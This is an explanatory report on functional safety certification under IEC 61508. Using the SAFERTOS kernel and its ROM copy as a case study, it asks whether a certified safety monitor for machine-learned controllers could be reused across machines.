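# Can a safety monitor for AI be certified once and reused, as SAFERTOS was?

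## Certified software, kernels and monitors: the basic ideas

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as the switch that cuts a machine's power when someone opens its guard. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. A manufacturer can have an independent company certify that a component conforms to IEC 61508, then sell that component for use in many different products. SAFERTOS, a small operating system kernel for embedded computers, is one such component. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, first certified it in 2007, according to *Certification and Standards*, published by its supplier, WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems. The supplier's application note, *Using SAFERTOS from ROM on Stellaris Microcontrollers*,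 describes a Texas Instruments chip that comes with a copy of SAFERTOS in its read-only memory.

Software that learns its behaviour from data fits this arrangement badly, so engineers often add a monitor, a small conventional program that can stop the machine. A supplier might hope to certify one monitor and sell it for use in many machines, as WITTENSTEIN did with its kernel. How far that could work depends on what an IEC 61508 certificate covers.

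### Hazards and safety functions

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Only some ways of protecting against a hazard count as functional safety. IEC's short guide to the standard (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor in the windings that switches the motor off is functional safety, because it has to respond correctly to what it measures. Thicker insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

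The guide's longer example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must come on before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. Together these requirements form the safety function, which is the action the system must carry out to keep this hazard within tolerable risk. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often someone lifts the cover.

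The blade's safety function involves the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake. If the brake pads are worn, the blade will not stop in a second, even with perfect electronics. The IEC guide states that nobody can determine functional safety without considering the whole system and its surroundings. A certificate for one component always leaves that work to the integrator, the organisation that builds the component into a complete system and answers for the system's safety.

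### Random failures and design faults

IEC 61508 separates failures by their cause. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a physical part has degraded. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing process or operating procedures, and only a change to one of these removes it. The distinction is not exact. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, called the definition of random failure incomplete, citing the case of a few stray photons that upset a bit of memory.

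The distinction is useful for hardware because engineers can calculate with random failures. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but a large number of relays fail at a fairly steady rate. Software has no such rate of its own. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that programs do not wear out or break, and that their faults are there from the beginning. A new copy of a faulty program has the same fault. All software failures are therefore systematic, and this report's later questions about reuse concern design faults.

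Software failures can still look random from outside. Butler and Finelli attribute this to the program's environment, which supplies varying inputs that occasionally trigger a fault. It therefore makes sense to ask how often a program fails in a given use. That failure rate depends on both the program and the use, so it may change when the program moves to another machine.

### The four safety integrity levels

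A safety integrity level (SIL) is the dependability required of a safety function. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a numerical band, and what it measures depends on how often the function has to act. In low-demand mode, where the function has to act less than once a year on average, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. In high-demand mode, where it has to act once a year or more, and in continuous mode, where it runs as part of normal operation, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from the standard, as given by Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*.

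| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a low-demand function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band, which means it may fail once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the function fails to prevent the hazardous event once in 200 years on average. In the other column, the upper edge of SIL 3 means one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous operation. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function needed about once a year.

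SIL 4 is the highest level, and the IEC treats its lower limits as the best that a relatively complex system can currently achieve. Lundteigen notes that some industries don't use SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions comply with it.

### Why software gets a systematic capability

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, so a component needs a different grade. The supplier can state failure rates for the component's hardware. For design faults, the standard provides systematic capability (SC), graded from 1 to 4 to match the four SILs. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) quotes the definition of SC as a measure of confidence that a component meets the matching SIL's requirements on systematic failures, for a specified function, when the user follows its safety manual. In that manual, the supplier states what the certificate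 covers and what the user must do for it to hold.

Reeve's example is a temperature transmitter with SC 2. Its function is to measure from 0 to 100 °C within 2 degrees and report the result as an electrical current. The grade means this measurement is good enough for a SIL 2 function if the unit is installed, used and maintained according to the manual. The grade does not cover a reading at 150 °C or any purpose the manual rules out.

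Suppliers usually earn the grade by how they develop the component. They write a specification, follow a defined lifecycle, review and test at each stage, and use techniques that become stricter as the grade rises. At SIL 3 and 4, the standard highly recommends automated checking of error-prone features of the programming language, but it makes no such recommendation at the two lower levels. Suppliers can also take other routes, including one based on a record of successful use, but every route ends with an assessor's judgement.

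The standard uses this indirect method because, according to the IEC, the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified". It lets a supplier or integrator treat the numerical target as met once all the requirements are satisfied. An SC 3 certificate for software is therefore evidence of careful work on a stated function, and it can be issued without anyone measuring a failure rate.

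In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it helps perform, and that someone should demonstrate that the software meets it. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so adequately. Their argument applies to conventional software as much as to machine-learned software, and it is a reason not to read "SIL 3" on a software certificate as a measured reliability.

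### What a real-time kernel does

A kernel is the core of an operating system. An embedded computer usually runs several separate tasks, such as reading a sensor, calculating a speed and sending a message. The kernel shares the processor among the tasks and passes data between them. In a real-time system, a correct result that comes too late may be useless or dangerous, so the order and timing of the tasks matter as much as their output.

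SAFERTOS gives each task a priority. Suppose a low-priority task is writing a log when a sensor signals that new data has arrived. The signal interrupts the processor, and a short routine handles it and marks the task waiting for the data as ready. If that task has the higher priority, the kernel switches to it at once. RISC-V International's *Safety-Critical Real-Time Operating System SAFERTOS Available with MiV RV32 Soft CPU* names this predictable, priority-based scheduling as the product's main safety requirement. The kernel does much the same job in a pump as in a vehicle, because it holds no information about what the tasks are for.

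### Learned controllers and the limits of testing

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its developers wrote for each situation. The developers choose examples or a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the results are good. Retraining the controller can change its behaviour.

The specification of a learned system is only implicit in its training data, and a reviewer cannot check its code line by line as for ordinary software. This undermines most of the evidence that an SC grade rests on. Classical assurance also requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* is considered infeasible for machine learning. In Lundteigen's reading, the 2010 edition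 of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. That may change, as a draft third edition that the IEC circulated in February 2025 adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

The remaining option is testing. If a program has a probability p of failing in any hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failure is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p failure-free hours. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables follow this rule. For the upper edge of SIL 3 in continuous operation, they give 30 million hours without failure for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%. One machine would take about 3,400 years to run 30 million hours, but a large operator could do it with a thousand machines in about three and a half years.

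Accumulating enough hours is easier than meeting two other conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood give. The testers must detect every failure, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who was sure that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good signal would not have revealed the fault, however many hours it lasted.

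Retraining adds a further difficulty, because the failure-free hours were recorded on the old version. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) classes retraining as a form of repair, and engineers have statistical models that use a program's history of failures and repairs to predict the reliability of its latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six conventional programs. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, even the fastest-improving program would have needed about 45,000 years of testing to expose the last fault that had to be removed. Their target is far stricter than SIL 3, so the figure does not apply directly, but the models did not remove the need for very long testing to reach very high reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also calls for faults found with simulated tasks to be confirmed in the field before anyone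 derives a failure rate from them.

A learned controller may be very reliable, but its developers cannot show this to the standard of SIL 3 by testing alone.

### A monitor with a fallback

One way around the problem is to stop relying on the learned controller for safety. A monitor is non-learned software that checks the controller's commands or the system's state, and overrides the controller when the system is about to break a fixed rule. A fallback then takes over, which can be a simple action, such as braking to a stop, or a simple controller. The learned controller can still do its job well or badly within the rule, but the safety function now depends on the monitor, its sensors and the fallback.

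The arrangement has long been used outside machine learning. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites its use in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, and recommends it as a way to limit reliance on learned components. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers a design in which the monitor's rule-checking parts, called guards, take information from a sensor that uses machine learning. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, so the paper argues that it is reasonable to keep machine learning out of them. It also warns that if the sensor and guard depend on similar input data, one bad input can cause both to fail.

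### Two meanings of "safety kernel"

Engineers use the phrase "safety kernel" for two things, and SAFERTOS is one kind while the monitor is the other. SAFERTOS is an operating system kernel that its supplier built to a safety standard. It runs tasks on time but has no rules about what the machine may do, so it will run a task on schedule even if that task calculates a dangerous speed.

The other meaning of "kernel" comes from computer security, where a small "security kernel" guards a whole system. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety. He concluded that it can rigorously exclude certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it must not do. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, describe a small kernel that enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so engineers can verify the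 kernel instead of large amounts of application code. A monitor is a safety kernel in this sense. Below, "kernel" means the operating system kernel, and "monitor" means the code that enforces the rules. The two can share a computer, with the monitor running as a task on SAFERTOS.

For example, an integrator might build a driverless warehouse vehicle in which a learned controller chooses the path and speed. A monitor running on SAFERTOS checks the vehicle's speed and its distance from people and obstacles against fixed limits. If the vehicle breaches a limit, the monitor's fallback is to brake it to a stop. The hazard is that the vehicle hits someone, and the safety function is to stop it before that happens.

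## What was certified in SAFERTOS, and what the read-only copy adds

### From FreeRTOS to SAFERTOS

SAFERTOS is a redesign of FreeRTOS, a free kernel for small embedded computers that Richard Barry wrote in about 2003. Barry worked for SAFERTOS's supplier at the time, according to WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Building on FreeRTOS for Safety Critical Applications* (2020). The company's *Upgrade from FreeRTOS to SAFERTOS* describes FreeRTOS as a fast kernel that uses little memory but lacks many checks that safety-critical applications need.

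The company's engineers therefore wrote new code instead of trying to certify Barry's. They kept his code's functional model, which describes how the kernel creates tasks, ranks them and passes messages between them, and put it through a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A HAZOP team goes through a design piece by piece and asks what would happen if each piece acted too late, with the wrong value or not at all. The team looked for weaknesses in the model and in the application programming interface (API), the set of functions that programs use to call the kernel. The engineers wrote safety requirements from these weaknesses, then took all the requirements through a SIL 3 development life cycle under IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software. The resulting code passed TÜV SÜD's 2007 certification at the first attempt.

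The two kernels are still similar enough that many developers build a prototype on FreeRTOS and switch to SAFERTOS when formal development starts, though the switch takes some work. FreeRTOS usually takes the memory for each new task from a shared pool at run time, so a task can fail to start if the pool has run out. SAFERTOS has no pool, so the developer sets aside memory for every task and message queue in advance, which makes it easier to show that there is enough for all circumstances. SAFERTOS also does more error checking and returns a status code from most calls. By default it uses the processor's memory protection hardware, which can block a task from writing outside its own area.

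Developers can also set many options when they compile FreeRTOS, and they can insert their own code into the kernel. Each choice produces a slightly different kernel, and tests of one are weak evidence about another.

### What each certificate covers

SAFERTOS is certified separately for each combination of processor and compiler, including the compiler's version and settings. Its supplier, WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, reports more than 40 TÜV SÜD certifications in *Reduce Certification Effort*.

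A compiler translates the source code that engineers write into the machine code that a processor runs. The same line can be translated differently by another version of the compiler, or by the same version with different optimisation settings, which control how far it rearranges a program to make it faster or smaller. The translated program may have different timing, or contain a fault that is not in the source. Tests run on the machine code, so their results apply to the combination of compiler version and settings that produced it.

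The structure of SAFERTOS limits the work needed to support a new combination of processor and compiler. According to WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, about 80% of the code is a core that all variants with the same major version number share. The rest is a portable layer that handles whatever is specific to each processor and compiler. Even chips with the same processor core can need different libraries. The NXP K64F microcontroller has an Arm Cortex-M4 core but a different memory protection unit from Arm's standard one, so a SAFERTOS library for the K64F will not run on generic Cortex-M chips, as the company warns developers who download its demonstration.

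To make a variant for a new processor, the supplier's engineers write a portable layer with its own documents and join it to the core. They then run all the verification and validation tests on the complete kernel, even though the core has not changed. They reuse the core's requirements, design and test procedures, but not its old test results.

TÜV SÜD examines only some variants. The supplier, WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, submits several at least once a year, typically for a major new version, a new processor architecture or a customer's request. A customer who wants a certificate for a particular combination of processor and compiler can buy one as an extra. When the supplier calls SAFERTOS "pre-certified", it means TÜV SÜD has certified previous versions of the kernel and its documents. The integrator of the warehouse vehicle could therefore buy a variant for the right processor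 and compiler, developed and tested in the supplier's usual way, and still have no TÜV SÜD certificate for that combination.

The certificate itself is short. One that TÜV SÜD issued to Wind River (2022) for another operating system, VxWorks 7, lists the product, the level (SIL 3) and the relevant parts of IEC 61508. It also makes a separate report mandatory, and the product complies with the standards only together with the current version of that report. If SAFERTOS's certificates follow the same form, the certificate alone does not show an integrator everything that TÜV SÜD's approval depends on.

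IEC 62304, for medical software, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, support certification only of the final product, not of its software components. For these markets, a supplier can offer a "certifiable" kernel with evidence that the manufacturer may use.

### SIL 3 or SIL 4?

WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems describes SIL 3 as the highest level possible for a software-only component. *Functional Safety Made Simple* (Cox, 2025) reports that SGS-TÜV Saar, another certification company, has since certified a competitor's kernel to a higher level, IEC 61508 SIL 4. The competitor, RTOSX, built its kernel by restructuring an existing one, ThreadX, and adding features such as an optional check on the integrity of the kernel's data while it runs.

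The standard's grades for systematic capability also run up to 4, so the supplier's statement does not hold as a general rule about software. It may reflect a limit on hardware. According to Texas Instruments' *Hercules MCU* (2015), SIL 3 is the highest level that a microcontroller can attain, while SIL 4 requires hardware that tolerates at least one fault. A kernel on a single chip cannot provide this tolerance, so an integrator who used a SIL 4 kernel in a SIL 4 safety function would still need redundant hardware.

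### The Design Assurance Pack

In *My SafeRTOS notes* (2016), an engineer who works on other safety-critical systems suggests that buyers of a component that complies with IEC 61508 are in effect paying for the supplier's safety analysis. For SAFERTOS, that analysis comes in the Design Assurance Pack. According to WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, a typical pack contains about 70 documents, the source code, demonstration programs and the software to run the tests.

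An assessor who wants evidence that the kernel always runs the most urgent ready task can start from that requirement in the software requirements specification. The design documents describe how the code meets the requirement, the test descriptions define how to check it, and the test report contains the results. Engineers call these links traceability. In the supplier's experience, missing traceability and test evidence delay certification more often than functional problems do.

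The pack's HAZOP report covers the hazards, the measures against them and the risks that remain. A separate review checks the API for ways a user might call a function unsafely. Because the code is divided into a core and a portable layer, some test descriptions apply to the common parts of the kernel and others only to the variant the customer has bought. Another document lists everything in the release with its checksums, short codes calculated from each file, so that a customer can confirm they have the right files.

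The supplier considers the safety manual the most valuable document in the pack. It explains how to install and integrate the kernel, and lists the assumptions of use, which are the conditions about hardware, settings and surroundings on which the certificate depends. WITTENSTEIN's engineers did not know which products would use SAFERTOS, so they had to assume what the safety goals would be. RISC-V International points out that developers have to confirm that these goals suit their own project. For the warehouse vehicle, the integrator would have to check that the kernel meets the monitor's needs by running urgent tasks on time within the manual's limits.

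The supplier also advertises a 100% success rate in certification and no safety incidents in the field. It gives no hours of operation with this claim, so nobody can use it to calculate the kind of failure rate that Ladkin and Littlewood ask for.

### The copy in read-only memory

The LM3S9B96 is the chip with SAFERTOS in its read-only memory (ROM). Luminary Micro, a Texas chip maker, announced it in March 2009, and Texas Instruments later acquired the product line. Customers usually receive SAFERTOS as source code and compile it for their own product, but the LM3S9B96 already contained the kernel as machine code. The chip's price included the licence, which Luminary Micro said would save developers tens of thousands of dollars. WITTENSTEIN sold the Design Assurance Pack separately.

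According to WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, a developer connects a program to this copy by adding a header file to the program's source code. The header contains a jump table, which links the name of each kernel function to its place in the ROM. When the program calls the function that creates a task, for example, the table directs the processor to that function's code.

The developer then reserves the first 524 bytes of the chip's working memory for the kernel's changing data and enters three ROM addresses in the interrupt vector table, the list the processor uses to find the routine for each interrupt. One of these addresses is for the regular timer tick, which lets the kernel keep time. The program can then call SAFERTOS in the normal way.

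The developer cannot change the kernel's settings. Tasks can have priorities from 0 to 10, with 10 the most urgent, according to Texas Instruments' *SafeRTOS User's Manual* (2009). The source code versions don't have this limit. Eleven levels would be enough for many products, because any number of tasks can share a level and take turns. In the warehouse vehicle, the integrator could put the monitor at level 10 and tasks such as logging at lower levels.

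The ROM copy also fixes the interrupt threshold at 191. The chip's Cortex-M3 processor gives more urgent interrupts lower priority numbers. An interrupt routine that calls the kernel must have a priority number of 191 or higher, and a lower number may crash the system. WITTENSTEIN wrote separate instructions for the LM3S9B96 that override its general manuals.

In exchange for these restrictions, the integrator's compiler no longer affects the kernel. The kernel was compiled before the chip went into production, and every chip with the same ROM contains the same machine code. If an integrator switches compilers or changes the optimisation settings, only the integrator's own program changes. With the source code version, the same step would produce a kernel that the existing tests and certificate do not cover.

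The kernel in ROM is already compiled, but the compiler used for the application still matters. The application has to pass values in the form the kernel expects and place its memory buffers at suitable addresses. The supplier's demonstration programs use special compiler features to place the buffers. The integrator therefore still has to check the application's calls to the kernel.

Another reason Luminary Micro gave for using ROM is that nobody can modify the code, accidentally or maliciously. This protects the kernel's instructions but not the data the kernel keeps in ordinary working memory.

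### Certification and the "no retesting" claim

No certificate for the exact copy of SAFERTOS in the LM3S9B96's ROM appears in Luminary Micro's announcement, the user's manual or the supplier's application note, although the chip looks like an ideal candidate because it has one processor and one unchanging piece of machine code. In the manual, Texas Instruments says that TÜV SÜD certified the development process, which complied with parts 1 and 3 of IEC 61508 for SIL 3 projects, and that the developers used the same process throughout. TÜV SÜD may have examined the ROM copy too, but a customer could not tell from these documents. The chip came out a year before the IEC revised the standard in 2010, so the evidence available at its launch related to the earlier edition.

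Popular accounts of SAFERTOS make the stronger claim that the ROM kernel can run only in its original, certified configuration, so a company certifying a product does not need to retest the kernel. They cite a Texas Instruments white paper, SPRY180.

The supplier makes a similar claim about SAFERTOS in general, but for a different reason. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *SafeRTOS Now Available Pre-Certified to ISO 26262 ASIL D by TÜV SÜD* attributes the lack of retesting to the company's delivery of the kernel for a specific processor and compiler. A more recent product page, Texas Instruments' *WHIS-3P-MCURTOS*, attributes it to the Design Assurance Pack, which it says makes retesting on the target hardware unnecessary, though Texas Instruments disclaims responsibility there for information from its partners. Both claims depend on evidence that matches the customer's hardware and compiler,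 which a customer can have without any ROM.

The 2009 manual is worded much more cautiously. Texas Instruments warns that developers cannot claim conformity with IEC 61508, or any other specification, by "simply using SAFERTOS in an application". They must first put the whole system through a recognised verification process. A recognised independent organisation must then audit and accept the evidence. Until then, developers cannot even claim that SAFERTOS is suitable for a safety-critical application.

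These positions are compatible if "no retesting" means only that an integrator may not have to repeat the supplier's tests, provided the integrator has the results and can show that they apply to the copy in the chip. But the results come in the pack, so a developer who bought only the chip had a fixed kernel and very little evidence to show an assessor. *My SafeRTOS notes* contains a similar judgement about SAFERTOS in general, that using it does not make a product "plug and play SIL-anything" but does make the argument with an assessor easier.

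### What became of the chip

The disadvantage of ROM is that nobody can correct it after manufacture. The LM3S9B96's ROM held both SAFERTOS and a library of functions for controlling the chip's hardware, and early chips had faults in this library. Texas Instruments' *Stellaris LM3S9B96 RevB1 Errata* (2010) lists more than 80 functions that the ROM did not support and a few that gave wrong results, including one that could set a clock slightly off its intended rate. Texas Instruments advised developers to run copies of these functions from the chip's flash memory, which is rewritable, and corrected the ROM in a later revision of the chip.

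Neither this list nor its successor, Texas Instruments' *Stellaris LM3S9B96 RevB1 Errata* (2013), includes a fault in SAFERTOS. If one had appeared, the obvious fix would have been to load a corrected kernel into flash memory. Integrators who compiled that kernel themselves would again have needed evidence for their own compiler and settings.

The later list does include faults in the hardware beneath the kernel. In October 2012, more than three years after the chip's launch, Texas Instruments added one that affected working memory. After a particular sequence of instructions, a program that had changed part of a stored value could read back the old value. Compiling an application again can introduce that sequence, so an integrator would have to check each new compiled version. The ROM kernel's machine code is fixed, so engineers could check it once for all users. This is an advantage, but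 it helps only after someone has found the hardware fault.

In July 2014, Texas Instruments' *TEMPEST/INFERNO LM3S Product Discontinuance* (2014) announced the withdrawal of the LM3S9B96 and many related chips because their flash memory could become corrupted under certain conditions. The highest failure rate customers had reported was 0.3%, in chips with twice the flash memory of the LM3S9B96. Texas Instruments had found no workaround that completely prevented the fault. It accepted orders until July 2015 and set January 2016 as the last date for shipments. It told customers not to use the chips in any safety-critical application where a failure could injure people or damage property.

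The kernel was in ROM, where this fault could not affect it, but applications were normally in flash. If the warehouse vehicle's monitor had run on one of these chips, a single corrupted bit could have changed its speed limit from 1 metre per second to 3. SAFERTOS would still have run the monitor on time, but with the wrong limit.

Texas Instruments recommended the TM4C1294NC as a replacement, describing it as similar but not equivalent. Each SAFERTOS certificate applies to one processor, so an integrator who moved to the new chip would have needed evidence for a different variant. The ROM copy had been on the market for less than seven years, and some industrial machines stay in use much longer.

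### The argument for transfer

A supplier could try the same arrangement with a monitor for learned controllers. It would develop the monitor under a SIL 3 life cycle, fix the machine code and sell it with a pack of evidence. Integrators would install the monitor in their machines and retrain the controllers whenever they wished. The case for doing this has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence gathered once stays valid in later uses.
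2. One specification serves many applications.
3. Uncertified software cannot disturb the certified part.
4. If the monitor works, risk stays within its target whatever the controller does.
5. The hazards fit a fixed rule on quantities that the monitor can measure.

Conclusion: the controller may change without recertification of the monitor.

Premise 1 means the supplier's tests and reviews still count when the monitor goes into another machine. SAFERTOS supports this only within limits, because its supplier repeats the tests for every new processor and compiler. A monitor in ROM would avoid some of this retesting as long as the chip stayed in production.

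Premise 2 is easier to satisfy for a kernel than for a monitor, because a pump and a vehicle can use the same kernel but need different safety limits. A monitor's supplier could put these limits in configuration data that the fixed code reads, such as maximum speeds, braking rates and the sizes of protected zones. The specification would then cover the code for a whole family of machines, and each integrator would have to justify the settings for its own machine.

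Premise 3 matters whenever the monitor shares a computer with other software. A faulty logging task in the warehouse vehicle must not be able to overwrite the monitor's speed limit or delay its command to brake. If the learned controller runs on the same computer, the premise also applies to the controller and every future version of it.

Premise 4 is that when the monitor brakes, the vehicle stops in time, and does so reliably enough to keep the risk of a collision within its target. This must remain true even if a new controller drives towards people far more often than the old one did.

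Premise 5 requires that "do not hit anyone" can be written as a rule about quantities such as speed and distance. If the sensors cannot detect a person standing behind a rack, the monitor has no distance to compare with its limit.

The first three premises may be enough to keep the monitor's certificate valid after the controller changes, since the monitor's code and conditions of use stay the same. But the integrator also has to show that the whole vehicle is still safe with the new controller, and for that the monitor must satisfy premises 4 and 5 as well. Otherwise the monitor could meet its specification and the vehicle could still hit someone.

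SAFERTOS needed only premises 1 to 3. Its certificate covers only the kernel's own job, and the integrator deals with the hazards of the finished machine. Nobody had to show that SAFERTOS would keep risk within a target whatever the application did, or that a fixed rule could describe the hazards of every product containing it. The history of SAFERTOS therefore gives some evidence for premises 1 to 3 and none for the other two.

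## What carries over when a certified component is reused

The first premise of the argument for transfer is that evidence gathered once stays valid in later uses. IEC 61508 already lets suppliers of kernels and other components work on this basis, and other industries have similar arrangements. All of these arrangements have conditions, which determine how much of the existing evidence an integrator can rely on when a monitor moves to a new vehicle.

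### Certifying a component before its use is known

A supplier that develops a component for general sale has no finished machine to analyse for hazards, so it can't derive a complete safety function. It can still specify what the component will do and under which conditions, then claim that the component conforms to IEC 61508 within that specification. Engineers call a component with such a claim a compliant item. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), companies can reuse compliant items across sectors, and organisations such as the TÜVs frequently assess them.

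A monitor's supplier might claim that the monitor commands braking within 50 milliseconds of receiving a distance below the configured limit. The supplier can test this on a bench without knowing anything about the vehicle. Whether 50 milliseconds is fast enough depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the space available, which only the integrator knows. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in that time, and one moving at 6 metres per second covers 30.

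The supplier passes its claim to the integrator in the safety manual. The annex on these manuals in IEC (2010) is normative, so suppliers must follow it. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) turns the annex into a checklist for assessors. The manual must identify the exact software version and the hardware and tools that go with it. The supplier must also disclose outstanding faults, requirements it has not implemented, and the risks it leaves to the integrator. Other entries cover how the component handles faults, its safe state, and how competent the integrator needs to be.

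Every claim in the manual must be justifiable from the supplier's records or the integrator's own work. Without evidence to support an assessment of the component, the integrator can't use it in a safety-related system.

Even when a component is certified, the 61508 Association asks assessors to confirm that the certified version is the one the integrator intends to use, and that it suits the new product's hardware and software tools. They also have to check what the certificate excludes. It may leave out the protocol stack, for example, which is the software that handles network messages. If the warehouse vehicle's monitor receives its distance readings over a network, that exclusion would leave the integrator without evidence for the software that delivers them.

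### Three ways to justify existing software

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 gives three routes for existing software. The supplier may have developed it to the standard from the start, as WITTENSTEIN did with SAFERTOS. If not, the supplier can argue from the software's record in service (the "proven in use" route), or an assessor can examine the software and judge whether it is good enough.

To support an argument from proven use, the 61508 Association asks for auditable records of how many copies are running and a database of reported faults, with an allowance for faults that users never reported. The supplier then calculates a failure rate and compares it with the target for the SIL. Years on the market are not enough, and bulk sales of untraceable licences don't count because there is no evidence that anyone used them. The new use must also resemble the old ones. A good record in slow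 vehicles on level floors does not show that a monitor will be reliable in fast vehicles on ramps.

Code in ROM has an advantage because every copy is identical, so the supplier can add up their operating hours. A supplier who issues frequent updates has to justify quantitatively adding up the hours of different versions. Ladkin and Littlewood's figure for SIL 3 in continuous operation was 30 million hours without failure. Ten releases with 3 million hours each would reach that total only if an assessor agreed to treat them as one program. Copies in ROM would be harder to count, though, because every LM3S9B96 chip contained SAFERTOS whether or not the customer's program called it. The number of chips sold was therefore not the number of kernels running.

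In 2016 the IEC published a technical specification with explicit rules for proven use of software, but only for safety functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2. The 2010 edition of the standard had referred suppliers to its part on complete systems, which excludes software. The IEC also warned in 2016 that software can hold hidden internal states, so it may behave differently even when the recorded conditions are identical. For example, if a monitor averages its last five distance readings, its response to a new reading depends on the four before it. The IEC added that proven use could be difficult to demonstrate for software that takes analogue data or a clock signal as input. A vehicle's monitor would probably need both.

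If the software has too few hours in service, an assessor can examine it after development, but much of the work remains. The 61508 Association expects a full specification of what the software must do in its new application, as precise as for newly developed software of the same grade. It also expects a design specification, reviews and tests of all the code, and an analysis of every credible way the software could fail. Old software often has functions the new product doesn't need. The integrator must remove or disable these, separate them from the rest, or test extensively to show that they do not interfere.

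Suppliers can combine the three approaches. A supplier with a long-established product might rely on proven use for an old release, have an assessor examine the changes made since, and develop all later versions to the standard. A new SIL 3 monitor would have no service record, so its supplier would almost certainly have to follow the standard from the start.

### Changes in the third edition

A third edition of IEC 61508-3 is close to publication. Its main changes include adding the 2016 rules to the body of the standard and extending them to SC 3 and SC 4 (IEC, 2026). Suppliers of existing software would then have explicit rules for the grades that matter most to makers of kernels and monitors, but the evidence would be no easier to collect. A supplier moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 would need ten times as many failure-free hours. The IEC will also revise an annex on proven use in a companion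 part of the standard, adding new explanations and examples.

The new edition adds requirements on regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that it has not broken something else. This affects what a supplier should include with a component, because an integrator that receives only a report of test results can't repeat the tests after a correction. SAFERTOS's Design Assurance Pack includes the software to run them. The new edition also adds requirements for tools such as compilers, which matter to anyone who reuses source code and recompiles it.

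Voting on the final text of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the new edition appears, integrators have to work with the 2010 edition.

### Reuse in cars and aircraft

Under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, a supplier can develop a component without a particular vehicle in mind, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the safety requirements and setting it assumes, and develops the component to fit them. The vehicle's manufacturer later compares these assumptions with the real vehicle. If one is wrong, the manufacturer has to change the vehicle's design or have the component changed, and then assess the effect.

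This is very close to the treatment of a compliant item, but a component certified for cars does not automatically qualify for use in a warehouse. Gofore reports that makers of mobile machinery struggle to find complex sensors and computers that comply with IEC 61508, including the 3D laser scanners that a driverless vehicle might use. The third edition of IEC 61508 begins to address how these makers could use equipment developed under ISO 26262.

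Aviation regulators, like medical regulators, by default certify only the finished product. The supplier of an aircraft operating system traditionally had to resubmit its evidence for each new aircraft system, or trace the evidence back through an earlier approval and justify reusing it there. No procedure existed for passing accepted evidence directly from one company's project to another's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a standard approach to reusing certified software components in December 2004. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) quotes FAA engineer John Lewis calling it a "first in avionics". At the time, companies were weighing its cost against uncertain benefits. The FAA still listed the guidance as active in 2025.

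Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the developer claims full, partial or no credit for each objective in the aviation software standard, DO-178B. For each one, it also records its assumptions and the work left for the integrator. A monitor's developer might claim full credit for reviewing the source code against a coding standard, partial credit for analysing the timing and no credit for tests in the aircraft. If the integrator has anything left to do for an objective, the developer can claim at most partial credit, even if it has specified the task exactly. If an assumption fails, for instance because the integrator has changed the compiler options, the integrator can't claim any credit for that objective.

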